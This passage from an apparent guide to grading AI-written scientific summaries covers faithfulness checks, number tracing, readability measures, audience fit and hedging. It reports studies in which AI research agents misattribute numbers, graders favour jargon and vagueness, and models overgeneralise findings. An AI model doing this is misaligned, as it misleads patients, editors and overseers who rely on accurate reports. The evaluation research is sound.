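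In summaries of clinical trials, the most common problem may be material that the source never mentions. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had three models summarise 200 trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers such as insurers. One annotator scored 51 summaries on six criteria, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55. Factual accuracy, which covered numerical results, averaged 2.29, and the correct reporting of statistics averaged 2.73. With one annotator and 51 summaries, these averages are rough, and nobody can tell how far another expert would have agreed. But the pattern resembles the one in the Cochrane study, where unsupported claims far outnumbered contradictions.

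Williams also scored the summaries automatically with an entailment model, a small model that estimates whether one text implies another. Its scores correlated weakly (0.30) with the annotator's overall ratings and essentially not at all (−0.06) with the ratings for unsupported claims. Williams suggests that a plausible addition can get a normal score because nothing in the source contradicts it. But an entailment model should give a low score to anything the source doesn't imply. This one gave low scores to almost everything, with averages between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three generators, so it may have been too weak for the task. The result is weak evidence about large language models as graders, but it does show why checking that the source doesn't contradict a claim is a poor substitute for checking that the source supports it.

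### Real numbers in the wrong place

A summary can be wrong even when its numbers appear in the source. If a summary of the walking study stated that daily walkers scored 3.3 points higher, a search of the source would find 3.3, but as the upper end of the interval rather than the result.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and then write up the results. They found that the most common error with numbers was reporting a real number as the result of something else. The agents' saved files allowed each reported number to be traced to the experiment that produced it. Of the 211 results that an annotator labelled, 158 were traceable to the right source and 53 were not. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For instance, one paper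 reported a standard deviation (a measure of spread) as an average error. The other six numbers were missing from the files, which doesn't prove that the agents invented them.

Searching the files for the number is therefore almost useless as a check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. For each matching number in the files, it compares the words around the claim in the paper with the words that label the number in the file:

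score = shared words / √(words in either context × words around the claim)

The checker then repeats the calculation for ten slightly different numbers. It accepts the claim only if the claim's score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores for all ten. It accepted one paper's reported entropy of 0.8749, which matched a value of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. It rejected another paper's reported result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

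For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' guide, the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files. They tested both methods on 129 numbers not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable. Precision and recall here describe the checking method, not the generated text.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
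| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Rule-based checker | 57 | 51 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Both the checker and the model accept | 52 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The language model's excellent figures partly reflect the test set, in which 73% of the numbers were traceable. A method that accepted every number would have had a precision of 0.73. The model accepted 11 of the 35 untraceable numbers, and at that rate its precision would fall to about 0.76 on a set in which half the numbers were untraceable.

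The model agreed with the human labels less closely than two annotators agreed with each other. With four possible labels, the model's kappa was 0.55, while the annotators' was 0.89 on a subset of 48 numbers. When they judged only whether a number was traceable, the kappas were 0.64 and 0.96. The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the annotators' kappas were 0.75 and 0.83 before the first annotator reviewed the labels with an AI assistant and changed four that broke the written rules.

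The combination did so well because the two methods made different mistakes. The model wrongly accepted 11 numbers and the checker 6, but only one of these errors was common to both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have shared about two. The checker relies on exact words, so it can distinguish a standard deviation from an average when the file labels them differently. The model can follow a paraphrase but accepts some matches that are merely plausible. Two copies of the same language model, and perhaps a panel of similar models, would be less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

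However, this combination confirms only 51 of the 94 traceable numbers. The rest shouldn't be treated as false, since 43 of the 72 numbers that the checker rejected were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker approve what it can and using the model to sort the remainder for people to review. The two methods aren't fully independent, because the model was given only the matches that the checker's search had found.

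### The right verdict for different reasons

A grader can label a claim correctly for a reason an expert would not have given. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, studied this with 84 health claims, each of which cited a real study and misrepresented it. The fact-checking website HealthFeedback had published an expert explanation of what was wrong with each claim. The researchers asked three models for a verdict and an explanation, then broke the explanations into separate lines of reasoning. Each line began with a finding in the cited study, described how the claim failed to match it, and ended with a named fallacy such as hasty generalisation.

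When the models had the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 marked 74.6% of the claims as incorrect, Qwen3-32B 73.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 44.6%. Only 19.0% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched the experts', compared with 11.9% of Claude's and 10.2% of Qwen's. But when the researchers also accepted other reasoning that was based on the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to justify the verdict, between 80% and 87% of each model's reasoning passed. For a claim about hydroxychloroquine, for example, GPT-5 gave the expert's objection and added a valid one of its own.

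DeLucia and colleagues found that a grader and a clinician often gave different reasons for calling a medical answer incomplete. The newer study suggests that such differences may make the problem look worse than it is, because a misleading claim can have several faults. An editor still needs to check the grader's reason, since 13% to 20% of the models' reasoning failed, and a correct verdict with a bad explanation could lead to the wrong correction.

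These pass rates depend partly on one person's judgement. An author who knew which model had produced each explanation rechecked those that had first seemed unsupported by the study. After the recheck, 81.1% of Qwen's explanations were classed as differing from the experts' reasoning but supported by the study, up from 49.6%.

The verdict figures measure only recall because every claim was misleading, so a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%. All three models called more of the claims incorrect when they had no study to read. GPT-5 did so for 84.9% of them, compared with 74.6% when it had the full study. The models could reach the right verdict without checking the evidence, perhaps because they recognised well-known misinformation or were suspicious of health claims in general.

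### Faithfulness and truth

Claim-by-claim checking measures faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source, rather than truth. Suppose a programming error in the walking study had wrongly given the walkers 1.8 points. Sentence B would still match the published paper and get full marks, because the grader sees only the paper, and finding the error would take the original data or other studies. The same limit applies to the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced, because a number can come from the experiment that the paper describes even if that experiment was badly designed.

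A statement can also be true but unfaithful to its source. "Regular walking can lower blood pressure" is true, but in a summary of a study that measured only memory, it would be unsupported. A grader that relies on its own knowledge might accept it. It might also reject an accurate summary of a result that conflicts with what it learned in training. The rubric should therefore require the grader to use only the source and to quote the passage behind each label, so that an editor can check its work against the source.

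Faithfulness to a source is closer to truth when the source is more reliable, which is why claims are graded against Cochrane reviews. But the label still depends on what the source covers. Jung and colleagues give an example of an agent that supposedly misstated a treatment's effect. The agent wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain, while the review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Both could be true, because the agent's statement concerns one kind of surgery and the review's conclusion covers surgery more generally.

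## Judging whether the text suits its readers

A faithful summary can still be useless to its readers, as sentence C ("Ambulatory activity was associated with higher episodic-memory composite scores") would be to most patients. Audience fit is harder to check than accuracy because the grader has to guess what the readers know and need.

### Five parts of audience fit

An editor can't tell from a single score for audience fit whether to replace a word or add a paragraph. The table below divides audience fit into five parts. The faults it lists are invented examples for a patient summary of the walking study.

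| Part | Question for the grader | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Will these readers know the words? | "Ambulatory activity" instead of "walking" |
| Explained terms | Does the text explain each technical term it needs? | "Episodic memory" with no explanation |
| Assumed knowledge | Does the text rely on ideas these readers haven't met? | "The interval excludes zero" |
| Amount of detail | Is there enough detail to follow the point, and no more? | A list of every task in the memory test |
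| Relevance | Does the text tell readers what they need for their decision? | No word on whether taking up walking would help |

Sentence B ("The study suggested that older adults who walk daily may have slightly better memory") does well on the first four but fails the last. It got full marks for audience fit under the sample rubric because that rubric covered only whether readers could follow the text.

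Ondov and colleagues list five ways to deal with a difficult term: replace it with a common one ("heart attack" for "myocardial infarction"), explain it, use a broader term, add a familiar example, or leave it out. More than one may be right, so a grader should accept any that works. Deciding which terms are difficult is also a matter of judgement. When two annotators marked the expert terms in 400 abstracts, their agreement (F1) was only 0.52, partly because they disagreed about where a phrase began and ended.

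Explanations can also lower the accuracy score, because they usually come from outside the source and a strict claim-by-claim check would label them unsupported. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised health summaries, therefore checked restated findings against the abstract and explanations against passages from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's ordinary summaries scored 0.98 for restated findings and 0.64 for explanations. When the model also had a profile of the reader, its summaries supplied more of the help readers had asked for (0.55, up from 0.33), but the score for explanations fell to 0.51. Some of the failed explanations may be true, because the checker compared them with only five short passages.

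A text made of short words can still assume knowledge of an idea its readers were never taught. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons people gave for judging 90 explanations suitable for elementary school, high school or graduate readers. Wording was the most common reason, but people often justified the two higher levels by saying when students would meet the topic, and the elementary level by pointing to examples and analogies.

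The right details depend on what the readers have to decide. For the same clinical trial, Williams expected summaries for doctors to cover benefits, side effects, doses and patient eligibility. Patients needed a plain comparison of benefits and risks, while insurers needed the main outcomes, their statistical significance and how the treatment compared with others. The grading prompt should therefore describe both the readers and their decision, for example "patients with no scientific training who are considering a daily walk".

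Five separate scores may overlap in what they measure. Chan and colleagues asked 50 lay readers how well each summary matched their knowledge, explained unfamiliar ideas, focused on what mattered to them and felt tailored to them. The four ratings were highly correlated, at 0.72 for expert-written summaries and 0.80 for personalised ones. Separate scores are mainly useful for showing an editor what is wrong with a text.

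### Readability formulas

Long before language models, researchers estimated reading difficulty by counting words and syllables. The best-known formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, gives a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Sentence A, "The study demonstrated that walking improves memory in older people", has 10 words and 20 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59, or 11.9, which is near the end of high school. The table shows the effect of changing the verb, with sentence C for comparison.

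| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with "demonstrated" | 10 | 20 | 11.9 |
| A, with "suggested" | 10 | 19 | 10.7 |
| A, with "proved" | 10 | 17 | 8.4 |
| C (counting "episodic-memory" as two words) | 10 | 29 | 22.5 |

The formula does rate C as difficult. But changing "demonstrated" to "suggested" lowers the grade only because the word is one syllable shorter, not because it weakens the claim. "Proved" gets the lowest grade, so a developer who trained a generator to lower its Flesch-Kincaid grade could end up with more overclaims. Shuffling the ten words of sentence A into nonsense would leave its grade at 11.9.

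Most of these formulas were meant for other kinds of text, especially schoolbooks. Researchers typically chose their weights to fit scores on reading comprehension tests. Rudolf Flesch, whose work the Flesch-Kincaid formula builds on, wrote in 1948 that children's test answers were not the best guide to general readability, but that he had no data on how easily adults read. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, cite his remark as an early argument for measuring reading as it happens.

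A poor readability grade can also have more than one cause. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, asked five open models for very short summaries of biomedical abstracts. The models' summaries had average Flesch-Kincaid grades of 18.1 to 23.8, compared with 15.3 for researchers' summaries and 16.2 for the abstracts. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models used too much jargon. For gpt-oss, which had the worst grade, sentence length seems to matter more. Its sentences averaged 37.9 words, compared with 22.2 for the researchers, and by the formula this difference accounts for about 6 of the 8.5 grades between them. An editor would need to split those sentences before simplifying the vocabulary.

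### Model ratings of readability

Language models track human ratings of reading ease better than readability formulas do. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested eight formulas and five models on 60 summaries of scientific papers that people had rated for reading ease from 1 to 5. Flesch-Kincaid, the most common measure in the 18 papers on plain-language summaries that they surveyed, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the human ratings. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which accounts for how familiar the words are, reached 0.37. The five models' correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.56.

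The formulas don't measure how well a text explains its subject. One summary described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, explained that this is "a very serious lung disease" and said why the researchers wanted a new test. People gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or higher, probably because of the long medical terms.

The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, has an uncertain lead over the best formula, Dale-Chall, because only 60 summaries were tested. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from roughly 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall and from 0.36 to 0.71 for Llama. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

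Belem and colleagues' larger comparison supports the same conclusion. They used five collections of English text and a different correlation, Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures rank the texts and usually gives lower figures. The table shows results for the best simple measure overall (the number of difficult words), the best formula for each collection, and Llama 3.3 70B grading without examples. The table omits minus signs because some measures score difficulty and others score ease.

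| Texts | Difficult words | Best formula | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Explanations written by GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Explanations chosen by people | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| School science lessons | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The grader scored highest on every collection, but its lead on the GPT-4 explanations was small. Counting the total syllables in those texts gave 0.47, because GPT-4 tended to write longer explanations for advanced readers. For the scientific summaries and the school lessons, the grader predicted the level a writer had aimed at, so those two rows don't show how readers rated the texts. The scientific summaries also come from the same collection that Cachola and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

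The wording of the grading prompt affected what the grader penalised. When Belem and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100, the grader marked down texts with numbers and names, such as "The Barber of Seville". When they asked it to choose a school level, it was more sensitive to scientific terms and complex sentences. Penalising numbers would be a problem for scientific summaries, which often need them. The 0-to-100 scale also added little precision, because 81% of the scores on the school lessons took one of only three values.

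A readability rating doesn't measure audience fit. The scale Cachola and colleagues used runs from text that requires expert knowledge to text that anyone can read. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied the same prompts to abstracts from a machine learning conference. A low score there means the public would struggle with the abstract, which may not matter to the conference's usual readers. To measure fit, a developer has to name the intended readers in the prompt instead of the general public.

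### Which summary lay readers prefer

Graders can also predict which of two summaries lay readers will find more useful. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (Goldsack, Scarton and Lin, 2025) compares lay summaries written from a single prompt with summaries written in two stages, where the model first answers four questions that the journal eLife asks its authors, including what background a newcomer needs and who might benefit from the findings. Four people with no biomedical experience and a panel of three small models each chose between the two versions for 20 articles per model that wrote summaries. The table gives the share of choices that went to the two-stage version and the average Flesch-Kincaid grade of each version.

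| Generator | Lay readers | Model panel | Grade, single prompt | Grade, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20% | 35% | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 40% | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Mixtral | 55% | 60% | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 80% | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| DBRX | 70% | 85% | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The panel favoured the same version as the lay readers for all five generators. Choosing the version with the lower reading grade would have matched the readers' preference for only two. With Llama 3, the readers preferred the version that scored more than a grade and a half harder on the formula.

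In every comparison, the panel chose the two-stage version more often than people did, by 5 to 15 percentage points. That is a difference of one to three articles out of 20, so it could be chance, but a developer who relied on the panel might overestimate the benefit of the extra stage. The figures are also totals, so they don't measure how often the panel and people agreed on individual articles.

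Measures built to assess simplification are not necessarily better than general ones. Ondov and colleagues compared automatic measures with expert reviews in the PLABA contest, and the two measures designed for simplification had the weakest correlations with the reviews. One of them, SARI, counts the words a rewrite keeps, adds and deletes. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, did much better. Even so, the measures' rankings of the systems differed from the experts'.

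The organisers also had to revise the experts' criteria. In the first year, the experts judged 98% of the outputs they reviewed to be perfectly fluent, so the organisers replaced fluency with brevity. A grader's rubric could also contain a criterion that nearly every text passes, which would take up space in the prompt and give an editor almost no information.

### Seeming clear and being understood

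All the ratings so far record how readable a text seems. A publisher of patient information needs to know whether patients understand it, and people can misunderstand a text they find clear. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 members of the public assessed AI-written summaries of nine clinical scenarios. At least 89.5% of them called each summary clear, but the share who understood the content correctly ranged from 63.0% to 87.4% across the summaries.

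Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared ratings and understanding on the same texts. They took 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a plain-language summary by a person and six by GPT-4, and recruited 150 lay readers online. The readers rated the summaries and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results. Three ways of measuring readability gave three different results:

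- **Formulas:** all six GPT-4 versions scored as easier to read than the human-written one.
- **Ratings:** readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries about the same for simplicity.
- **Questions:** readers got more answers right after reading the human-written summaries.

GPT-4 is now old, and many of the readers may not have been paying attention. The comparison of human and GPT-4 summaries used all 1,346 responses, but only 459 passed later checks on attention and time taken. In other studies, readers did better with the models' summaries. Neuroscience News reports an experiment by Markowitz in which people understood GPT-4's summaries of papers better than the researchers' own. In the study by Chan and colleagues, readers scored higher on comprehension questions after reading personalised summaries from GPT-5.2 than after reading expert-written ones (9.83 against 9.03 on average). But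 the readers had first asked a chatbot at least three questions about each study, so the summaries may not fully explain the higher scores.

It is less clear whether ratings can replace comprehension tests. Chan and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (0.08 at most), but they appear to have compared the 50 readers with one another. This suggests that readers who gave generous ratings did not understand more, but highly rated summaries could still have been easier to understand. The personalised summaries had both higher ratings and higher comprehension scores. Guo and colleagues allowed for differences between readers and between abstracts, and found a weak link between higher ratings and better answers. Ratings for faithfulness and for useful background information predicted understanding slightly better than ratings for simplicity.

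Even a grader that matched lay ratings perfectly might therefore not reliably predict what readers understand. Guo and colleagues also tested ten automatic measures against the readers' answers, and only QAEval clearly predicted them. QAEval takes questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary. None of the ten was a model applying a rubric, so the study can't show whether such a grader would do better.

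Developers can run a small comprehension test. Goldsack and colleagues had lay readers read only the summary of a research article, then answer four open questions about the article, such as what the key findings were and why they mattered. Three experts judged the answers. For the walking study, a useful question would be "Does this study show that taking up walking will improve your memory?" Someone who had read sentence A would probably say yes. If readers often answer incorrectly about texts that the grader scores highly, the rubric or the pass mark needs to change.

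Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested how well automatic measures predict the effort of reading a text. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles in original and simplified versions, recording how long people looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back. Readability formulas, commercial systems and leading language models all poorly predicted how much the simplified versions eased reading. Simple properties of the words usually predicted this better, especially surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. The results may differ for scientific text.

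### Jargon and vague statements

Graders may also reward text that suits its readers badly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers to the same question. A model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one example, a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight became a jargon-filled version that began "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". An example of vagueness was "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

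For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and of general models used as graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for both jargon and vagueness. The general models differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they chose the vague answer more often than people did. The evidence about jargon is therefore strongest for reward models.

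The human choices used to train reward models may be part of the cause. In a sample of that data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. The models seem to have amplified this slight preference. After further training on examples in which the jargon-filled or vague answer lost, their disagreement with people fell by 17.1% for jargon and 22.8% for vagueness.

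The graders in this experiment chose the better answer to a question, with no audience specified. A rubric that names patients as the audience might reduce the preference for jargon, though the experiment did not test this. Vagueness is harder to catch because it can also pass the other checks. "Walking is linked to healthy ageing" uses easy words and makes no precise claim that a grader could find false, but it tells a patient almost nothing about the study. The questions about detail and relevance are most likely to catch it.

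The test with planted errors also works for audience fit. A developer can take summaries that lay readers have approved, add jargon or remove the specifics, and count how often the grader fails to lower the score.

### General statements that readers take differently

Plain words can mean different things to different readers. "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could refer to some people, most people or everyone. Linguists use the term "generics" for sentences like this, which make a claim about a whole group without a word such as "some" or "most". Scientists often report results in generics, and models often add them when they summarise research.

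In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, both on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions. The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

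| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The gaps between people are modest, at half a point or less, but they matter when a scientist writes for the public. A biomedical researcher may write "walking improves memory in older people" and mean an average effect in studies like this one, while a patient may take it as a promise. The sentence could therefore mislead readers of a leaflet even if it is acceptable in a note to colleagues. Knowledge of the field seems to matter more than general education, because experts from other disciplines did not differ significantly from laypeople.

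Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to interpret. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time, which was closer to the human responses.

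These were survey answers, so they don't show how either model would score a summary against a rubric. But ChatGPT-5's reasons suggest that a grader could rate a generic highly for audience fit because it is short and clear, even though the intended readers will take it too broadly. One remedy is to add this question to the audience-fit criteria: "Would these readers think the finding applies to more people than the study supports?" For the walking study, the grader should check whether patients could tell that the participants were aged 60 to 75 and that the difference was an average, so some daily walkers would not have shown it.

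## Comparing the strength of a claim with its evidence

"Walking improves memory in older people" would be a fair summary of several large randomised trials that agreed with one another. As a summary of one observational study of 412 adults, it is an overclaim. The words are the same in both cases, so a grader can't judge hedging from the wording alone. It has to estimate how much the sentence asserts and how much the study can support, then compare the two:

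mismatch = claim strength − evidence strength

The mismatch is the strength of a claim minus the strength of its evidence, so it is positive for an overclaim, negative for an underclaim and close to zero for a well-hedged sentence. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) calls these two quantities linguistic certainty and epistemic certainty. They have no common scale, so the formula describes the task but a program can't calculate it. Graders approximate the mismatch, for example by asking how much a sentence would have to change to fit the evidence.

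Both kinds of error can mislead patients, who may expect walking to protect their memory after reading an overclaim or dismiss a small but real finding after reading an underclaim. A grader that penalises only overclaims also encourages needless hedging, because a generator can get full marks by adding "may" to every sentence.

### Five components of claim strength

A sentence's strength comes from several parts of its wording, and a grader can check each one. The table does this for three of the invented sentences about the walking study:

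- (A) "The study demonstrated that walking improves memory in older people."
- (B) "The study suggested that older adults who walk daily may have slightly better memory."
- (D) "It is unclear whether walking and memory have any connection."

| Component | What the study supports | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Found" for the participants, "suggested" for older adults in general | "Demonstrated" is too strong | "Suggested" fits | "It is unclear" is too weak |
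| Causal language | A link | "Improves" is too strong | "Who walk daily may have" fits | "Connection" fits |
| Scope | Adults aged 60 to 75 | "Older people" is a little broad | "Older adults" is a little broad | No group, so it covers everyone |
| Tense | Past, for what happened in the study | Present, as a general truth | Present, softened by "may" | Present, as if about all research |
| Size of effect | 1.8 points out of 100, perhaps only 0.3 | Missing, so readers may imagine a large effect | "Slightly" fits | Missing |

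Most of the overstatement in A comes from its causal language. If an editor changes only the first verb, to give "The study suggested that walking improves memory in older people", patients will still read that walking is the cause. If the editor keeps "demonstrated" but changes "improves memory" to "is linked to better memory", the sentence is much closer to the evidence, because the study did find a link.

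D needs a similar change. "It is unclear whether walking improves memory" would be correct, since the study can't establish a cause. D is an underclaim only because it applies "it is unclear" to the connection itself.

Whether a sentence needs a hedge depends on its scope and tense. "In this study, daily walkers scored 1.8 points higher on a memory test" describes what happened to the participants, so it is accurate without "may" or "suggests", and a rubric that required a hedge in every sentence would wrongly fail it. A sentence needs a hedge when it extends the result to people outside the study or explains why the result happened.

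### Hedging about the generator's own knowledge

A hedge can reflect limited evidence, as in "The study suggested that walking may help memory," or the generator's uncertainty about what the paper says, as in "I think the study had about 400 participants." The second kind rarely belongs in a summary, because the generator has the source and can check it.

Some graders measure only the second kind. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had 80 models answer exam questions, then used a separate grader to score from 0 to 1 how certain each model seemed about its own answer, based on its hedges. In one example from the grader's prompt, an answer about a television series begins with "I think" and gets 0.8. Such a score could help someone decide whether to trust a chatbot that is answering from memory. But a grader with the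 same prompt might give sentence B a low score for certainty, even though B describes the evidence correctly.

Hedges are not a very reliable guide to a generator's confidence either. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question several more times and counting the new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedge, such as "I think" or "it is likely". For GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average for a hedge was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. The same hedge therefore went with different levels of confidence in different sets of questions.

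Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ranked their hedges came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences with no hedge, the average rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rubric for scientific summaries should therefore require the grader to compare each hedge with the study's evidence and ignore how confident the generated text sounds.

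### Why counting hedges fails

Counting hedges, the simplest automatic measure of caution, gives the wrong result for the walking study. Sentence B contains two obvious hedges, "suggested" and "may", while D contains only "unclear". A program that counts hedges would rate B as more cautious, although D denies the finding.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared hedge counts with human judgement. Trained annotators used a six-point scale to rate how certain findings from news stories and journal abstracts sounded. Sentences with more hedges sounded less certain, but the correlation was only 0.55 in magnitude, so hedge counts accounted for about 30% of the variation in the ratings. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship," contains no hedge from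 their list but clearly expresses doubt about the cause.

Words other than hedges carry much of the information. On sentences held back for testing, the predictions of a statistical model that used only the frequency of each hedging word had a correlation of −0.02 with the ratings. A model that used all the words reached 0.55, and SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers, reached 0.63.

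It also matters what the doubt is about. Pei and Jurgens labelled six aspects of a finding that a writer can present as certain or uncertain:

| Aspect | Invented example of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Number | "About 400 adults took part" |
| Extent | "Walkers scored somewhat higher" |
| Probability | "Walking is possibly associated with memory" |
| Condition | "Memory might improve if people walked every day" |
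| Framing | "We suspect that walking helps" |
| Suggestion | "Older adults should probably walk more" |

Doubt about probability or about what people should do made a whole finding sound much less certain, while doubt about a number or an extent had only a small effect. "Possibly associated" therefore weakens a claim much more than "about 400 adults" does, even though each phrase contains one hedge.

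Even a perfect measure of how certain a sentence sounds would cover only half of the comparison, because it doesn't include the evidence. B's two hedges suit a claim based on one observational study, but they would make the claim too weak if ten large trials supported it.

A developer also has to decide how to combine sentence scores into one score for a text. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (Shao and Sourati, 2025) found that averaging the scores of sentences in research abstracts shrank the differences between papers, because most sentences were neutral and only a few expressed doubt. The study instead scored each paper by its least certain sentence. The equivalent for a summary is to report the sentence with the largest mismatch between claim and evidence, since careful sentences elsewhere don't make up for one that promises a cure.

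### Turning hedges into probabilities

If a grader could translate "likely" or "possibly" into a number, it could compare that number with the evidence. Models put such words in a sensible order. Tao and colleagues gave their grader sentences such as "Laura believes it is probable that their boss owns a blue car" and asked for the probability that the statement was true from Laura's point of view. Of the 13 expressions they tested with many names and statements, "almost certain" ranked near the top and "highly unlikely" near the bottom.

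Going from numbers to words is harder. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) simulated predictions of events such as floods and cancer, each made up of 100 probabilities. The centre of these probabilities showed how likely the event was, and their spread showed how uncertain the prediction was. Nine models chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers, with a deduction for phrases the model never used.

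GPT-5.4, the best model in the test, scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the numbers. Stating the centre and concentration of the predictions in the prompt did not help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic. The scores depend on how uncertainty is defined. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance, a standard measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Most of the models were also small, and forcing them to choose from a list may have made them look worse than they would in ordinary writing.

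This weakness matters because a study's strength depends heavily on how uncertain its results are. A generator that tends to use moderate phrases might describe a pilot study of 20 people and a trial of 20,000 in the same words. A grader with the same tendency might accept both descriptions, though the experiment did not test grading.

A more basic problem with probabilities is also that neither "the study suggested" nor the evidence has an agreed numerical value. The 95% interval in the walking study, 0.3 to 3.3 points, doesn't give the probability that walking improves memory, because it doesn't account for the possibility that healthier people walk more. Checking the verb, cause, scope, tense and size separately avoids having to invent a number for the claim or the evidence.

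### How often models broaden a conclusion

The large study of model summaries by Peters and Chin-Yee is good evidence that overclaiming was common in models from 2023 to early 2025. The texts were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Two researchers read each text and each summary and marked its conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

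- **Used a generic.** An example is "parental warmth is protective".
- **Used the present tense.** "Surgery was associated with fewer cancers" became "surgery is associated with fewer cancers".
- **Recommended an action.** A finding about a diet became advice that patients should consider it.

A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, marked 100 of them independently. Agreement was high, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95.

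One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote in its summary that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the doses, the placebo comparison and the time limit.

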